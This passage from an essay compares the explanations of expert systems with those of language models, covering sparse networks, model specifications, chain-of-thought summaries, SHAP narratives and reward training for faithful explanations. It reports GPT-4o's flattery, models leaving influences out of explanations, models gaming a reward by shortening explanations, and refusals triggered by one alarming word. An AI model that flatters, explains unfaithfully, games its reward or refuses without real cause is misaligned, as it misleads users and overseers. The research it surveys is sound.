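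Some researchers now change neural networks for the same purpose. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They then isolated the parts that carried out simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same type of mark that opened it. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks of similar ability, and the researchers could follow how some of them worked.

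This approach required much more computation than PATHFINDER's. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, and they had difficulty keeping larger ones readable. PATHFINDER's designers made the program reason with groups that pathologists already used, but researchers who train a sparse network have to work out afterward what each unit does and then test their interpretation by changing the unit.

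If a company trains a sparse network but still serves its customers with an ordinary one, the sparse network is only a surrogate. Its units may be easy to understand but reveal little about how the ordinary network works. PATHFINDER avoided this problem because its designers changed the same program that produced the questions.

### Putting the developers' reasons on record

XPLAIN kept the medical reasons from which it had derived a program. Companies that make language models now publish long documents about how their models should behave, often with reasons. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Much of the constitution's January 2026 version explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. A user who wonders why a model refuses some requests can read what the developer intended.

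Developers also use these documents in training. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training material. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the text of safety policies and collected answers in which its reasoning referred to them. They then trained the model on those answers without the policies in the prompt, so that it would learn to recall the relevant policy.

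Even so, the path from a reason to the model's behaviour is much less direct than in XPLAIN. XPLAIN's program writer copied a method, filled in "calcium", and recorded where the copy came from. When a developer trains a language model, a sentence in a specification may influence thousands of examples or grades. Each of these slightly changes a huge number of weights, which also depend on everything else in the training data. No set of weights implements the policy on medical advice in the way that one piece of XPLAIN's code performed the calcium check.

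A developer could adapt the deletion test described earlier for XPLAIN by removing a sentence from a specification, retraining the model and comparing the two models. This would require at least part of an expensive training run, probably repeated several times because training involves chance. If the models behaved differently, the developer would know that the sentence affected the model's general tendencies, but not why the model gave a particular answer to a particular user.

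A specification can also describe the developer's wishes accurately but not the model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The Model Spec already instructed models to avoid this. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check.

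OpenAI's record of the model's training was more useful here than the specification because it included a change that could have caused the problem. The evidence is stronger in the case where Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, because Google had a comparison run. Records like these can support causal claims about a model's tendencies, but they help outsiders only if the company publishes them in enough detail.

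The specification gave people a standard for calling the flattery a fault. Swartout's recorded reasons did more, because a failed derivation exposed the myxedema error. A language model's training can continue when the model departs from the specification, so somebody has to notice the behaviour.

When asked why it refused a request, a model that has learned its specification may cite a policy that fits the refusal well, much as RIETO cited a textbook rule that fitted the lathe plan. The citation shows that the refusal is consistent with the policy, but the model might have refused because of one alarming word. Rewording the request without that word would test this better than asking the model again.

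### Reconstructions with a label

Wick and Thompson's REX built its explanations separately from the expert system's reasoning. Language models have made this much easier, and many people now read such explanations daily. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it hid the model's chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. Competition was one of several reasons OpenAI gave. Another was that it wanted to monitor an unaltered chain, so it would not train the chain to suit users or company policy, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text.

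This arrangement helps faithfulness because a company can make the summary polite and readable without putting the same pressure on the chain. That pressure was the problem in Google's accidental experiment. But a reader of the summary is two steps away from the computation. Suppose a chain mentions an influential hint 40% of the time, and the summary keeps the mention in 70% of those cases. The reader will learn of the hint only 28% of the time and, when it is missing, can't tell whether the chain or the summary left it out.

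Anyone who has both texts can check the second step fairly easily by seeing whether every claim in the summary appears in the chain and whether the summary includes the steps that the answer depended on. Companies could publish the results of such checks without publishing the chains. Even a perfect result would show only that the summary was faithful to the chain, which might still describe the computation inaccurately.

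Expert systems had a more dependable way to shorten an account of their reasoning. Southwick describes a system he had built in 1987 that announced each topic as it began work on it, such as trying to show that a man called John was unemployed. The announcements were reliable because the system used the same topic as a goal to choose its next question. A heading in a model-written summary is another model's description of a passage of text, though it may look the same on the screen.

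Language models can also turn attribution scores into prose. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends changes to a patient's medication, with SHAP scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. Few nurses could make much use of these numbers. A language model might write that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, and that this was the main reason for the recommendation.

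The scores support only part of that sentence. They assign kidney function the largest share of the difference from the model's average output, but they contain nothing about how the kidneys clear the drug. The language model added that from general medical knowledge. The prediction model may have learned only that certain test results tend to go with certain doses. The scores may also be misleading, as when SHAP assigned credit to a fever that the hospital's model did not use, and smooth prose makes readers less likely to suspect such an error.

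Martens, Hinns and colleagues tested narratives of this kind in *Tell Me a Story!*, and more than 90% of the members of the public they surveyed found those based on SHAP scores convincing. People also answered more questions about a credit decision correctly with a narrative than with the scores alone. The narratives therefore helped people understand the scores, but neither result shows that the scores described the model correctly.

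A label could preserve most of the benefit and prevent the main misunderstanding. For the medication example it might read:

- **From the attribution scores:** kidney function raised the output most, and blood pressure lowered it.
- **From general medical knowledge:** weak kidneys clear this drug slowly.
- **Not checked:** whether the recommendation would change if the kidney result were different.

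The nurse can then use the medical sentence as a second opinion and check whether it is true, without mistaking it for a report of what the model did. The last line also points to a test that someone could run. A label like this would have made Kühn and Birk's explanations much less open to the charge of deception.

Users might ignore these labels, which would then protect the company more than the patient. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which users typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers had intended. To test whether labels help, an experiment could give one group labelled explanations and another group unlabelled ones, include some bad recommendations, and count how often each group accepted them.

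### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

An expert system could print the rules it had used, so its builders had no reason to train it to report its reasoning. A language model can't print such rules, but researchers can test whether a piece of text changed its answer and, if it did, reward the model for mentioning that text. Cheah and colleagues tried this on two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion weights.

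In one of their examples, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" before "stayed late" and suppose that the model's answer changes to taking credit for the work. Because the inserted word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave it out.

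During training, the model receives the altered question and its answer and writes 16 explanations. A program searches each one for the inserted word and gives it a reward:

*r* is 1 if the word was influential and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true. Otherwise, *r* is 0.

The training method makes explanations that earn above-average rewards more likely. Half of the examples contained an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned the inserted text would earn only half of the possible reward. A second set of examples used opinions, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

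In each test, Cheah and colleagues used about 2,000 examples to measure how closely the model's mentions of insertions correlated with the insertions' influence on its answers. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions all the influential insertions and no others, and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to influence. They also trained separate copies of the models on the easier task of answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed the answer.

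| Inserted text | Model | Detecting influence, before training | Detecting influence, after training for it | Mentioning influence, after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| Random word | Qwen3 | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The last two columns match exactly for opinions in both models. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one pair of figures may be a copying error. The results for random words are therefore safer to rely on, and they show a clear improvement. If a model makes the two kinds of mistake equally often, a correlation of 0.536 means that mention and influence agree in about 77% of cases.

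The copies that had learned to detect influence generally did not disclose it when asked to explain an answer. They often wrote a generic statement instead, such as that the word had not affected the decision. A model that can answer a direct question about an influence may therefore still omit it from an explanation, and most users won't know which question to ask.

In ordinary use, far fewer than half of the words in a question would change the answer on their own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 words do, and the model is right about 77% of the words that matter and 77% of those that don't. It would mention about 38 of the 50 that matter and about 220 that don't, so roughly six in seven of the words it mentioned would have had no effect. A model might behave differently with such a mixture, but the published scores don't measure how reliable an ordinary explanation is.

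Searching for the inserted word is also a rough test of disclosure. An explanation could mention that Jordan secretly stayed late and still attribute the answer to something else. Another could be more faithful but fail the test because it described the secrecy in other words. Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. The models did not copy more of the question when they correctly mentioned the insertion, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they left it out. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a false mention, but they may also omit things a reader needs.

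Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential before the reward training and did not update the labels, although training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the answers shifting towards the old labels. They recommend recalculating influence at each step but did not measure how much the answers had changed.

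The training's most important limitation is with influences that nobody planted, because it carried over to new sets of questions but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama 3.1 scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but training on opinions did not carry over to random words, and Qwen3 showed no similar effect. In the hospital example, nobody suspected that the model was using the hour of the blood test, so nobody would have included it in the training. Staff who had suspected it could have tested the model directly by changing the hour.

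Cheah and colleagues contrast their method with MARIO, which rewards explanations that help another model predict the correct answer. That reward favours good arguments for the right answer, and a model could learn to omit an influence that would discredit its answer. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who trained models to resist biasing remarks. That may be the better remedy for a professor's opinion, since a model that ignores the opinion has nothing to disclose, but it doesn't suit facts that should affect the answer.

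### The case for useful explanations that may not be faithful

Meske and colleagues have recently argued for putting understanding first. They distinguish "How did the model arrive at this output?" from "Why does this make sense?" Developers and auditors, they argue, need an answer to the first question, while a nurse or a loan applicant often needs an answer to the second. They propose that systems answer both where necessary. For example, a loan officer could keep attribution scores for the regulator and give the applicant a plain-language explanation.

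The proposal is based on theories of explanation and on interviews with six nursing staff in Germany and six AI experts. This evidence shows that some practitioners want explanations connected to their own work, but not that the proposed explanations lead to better decisions.

The argument does more than defend persuasion, because correct medical reasoning can help a nurse catch a dangerous dose even though the model's actual computation may be meaningless to the nurse. Meske and colleagues also require explanations to respect fidelity, truthfulness and validity in the field. But they allow an explanation to come from outside the model's internal processes, and it is hard to see how fidelity to the model could constrain such an explanation unless someone compares the two.

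Mueller and colleagues, who include Clancey, warn that an explanation can persuade people without improving their understanding, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. More explanation may just make a system seem more trustworthy. They argue that a good explanation should increase trust where the system deserves it and distrust where it doesn't. They add that developers often release explanation methods without testing whether the methods help anyone achieve a goal.

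Asking "Why does this make sense?" also presupposes that the recommendation makes sense. A language model can produce a reasonable medical argument for many recommendations, including wrong ones. RIETO could at least report that it had found no rule to support a cutting speed. An explanation component that never fails to find support provides no evidence about the recommendation, however good its arguments sound.

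Developers can measure this by giving the component a mixture of good and bad recommendations and counting how many of each it justifies. Suppose 80% of a system's recommendations are good, and the component produces a convincing justification for 95% of the good ones:

| Share of bad recommendations it also justifies | Chance that a justified recommendation is good |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 30% | 93% |

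In the first case, the justification has raised the nurse's chance of being right by one percentage point, but it may have raised the nurse's confidence by much more. In the second, the justification is useful evidence even if it is unrelated to how the system reached its recommendation, so the component that produces it would be worth keeping as a second opinion. The nurse would still need a faithful explanation, or a direct test of the model, to find out whether the model will be wrong about the next patient.
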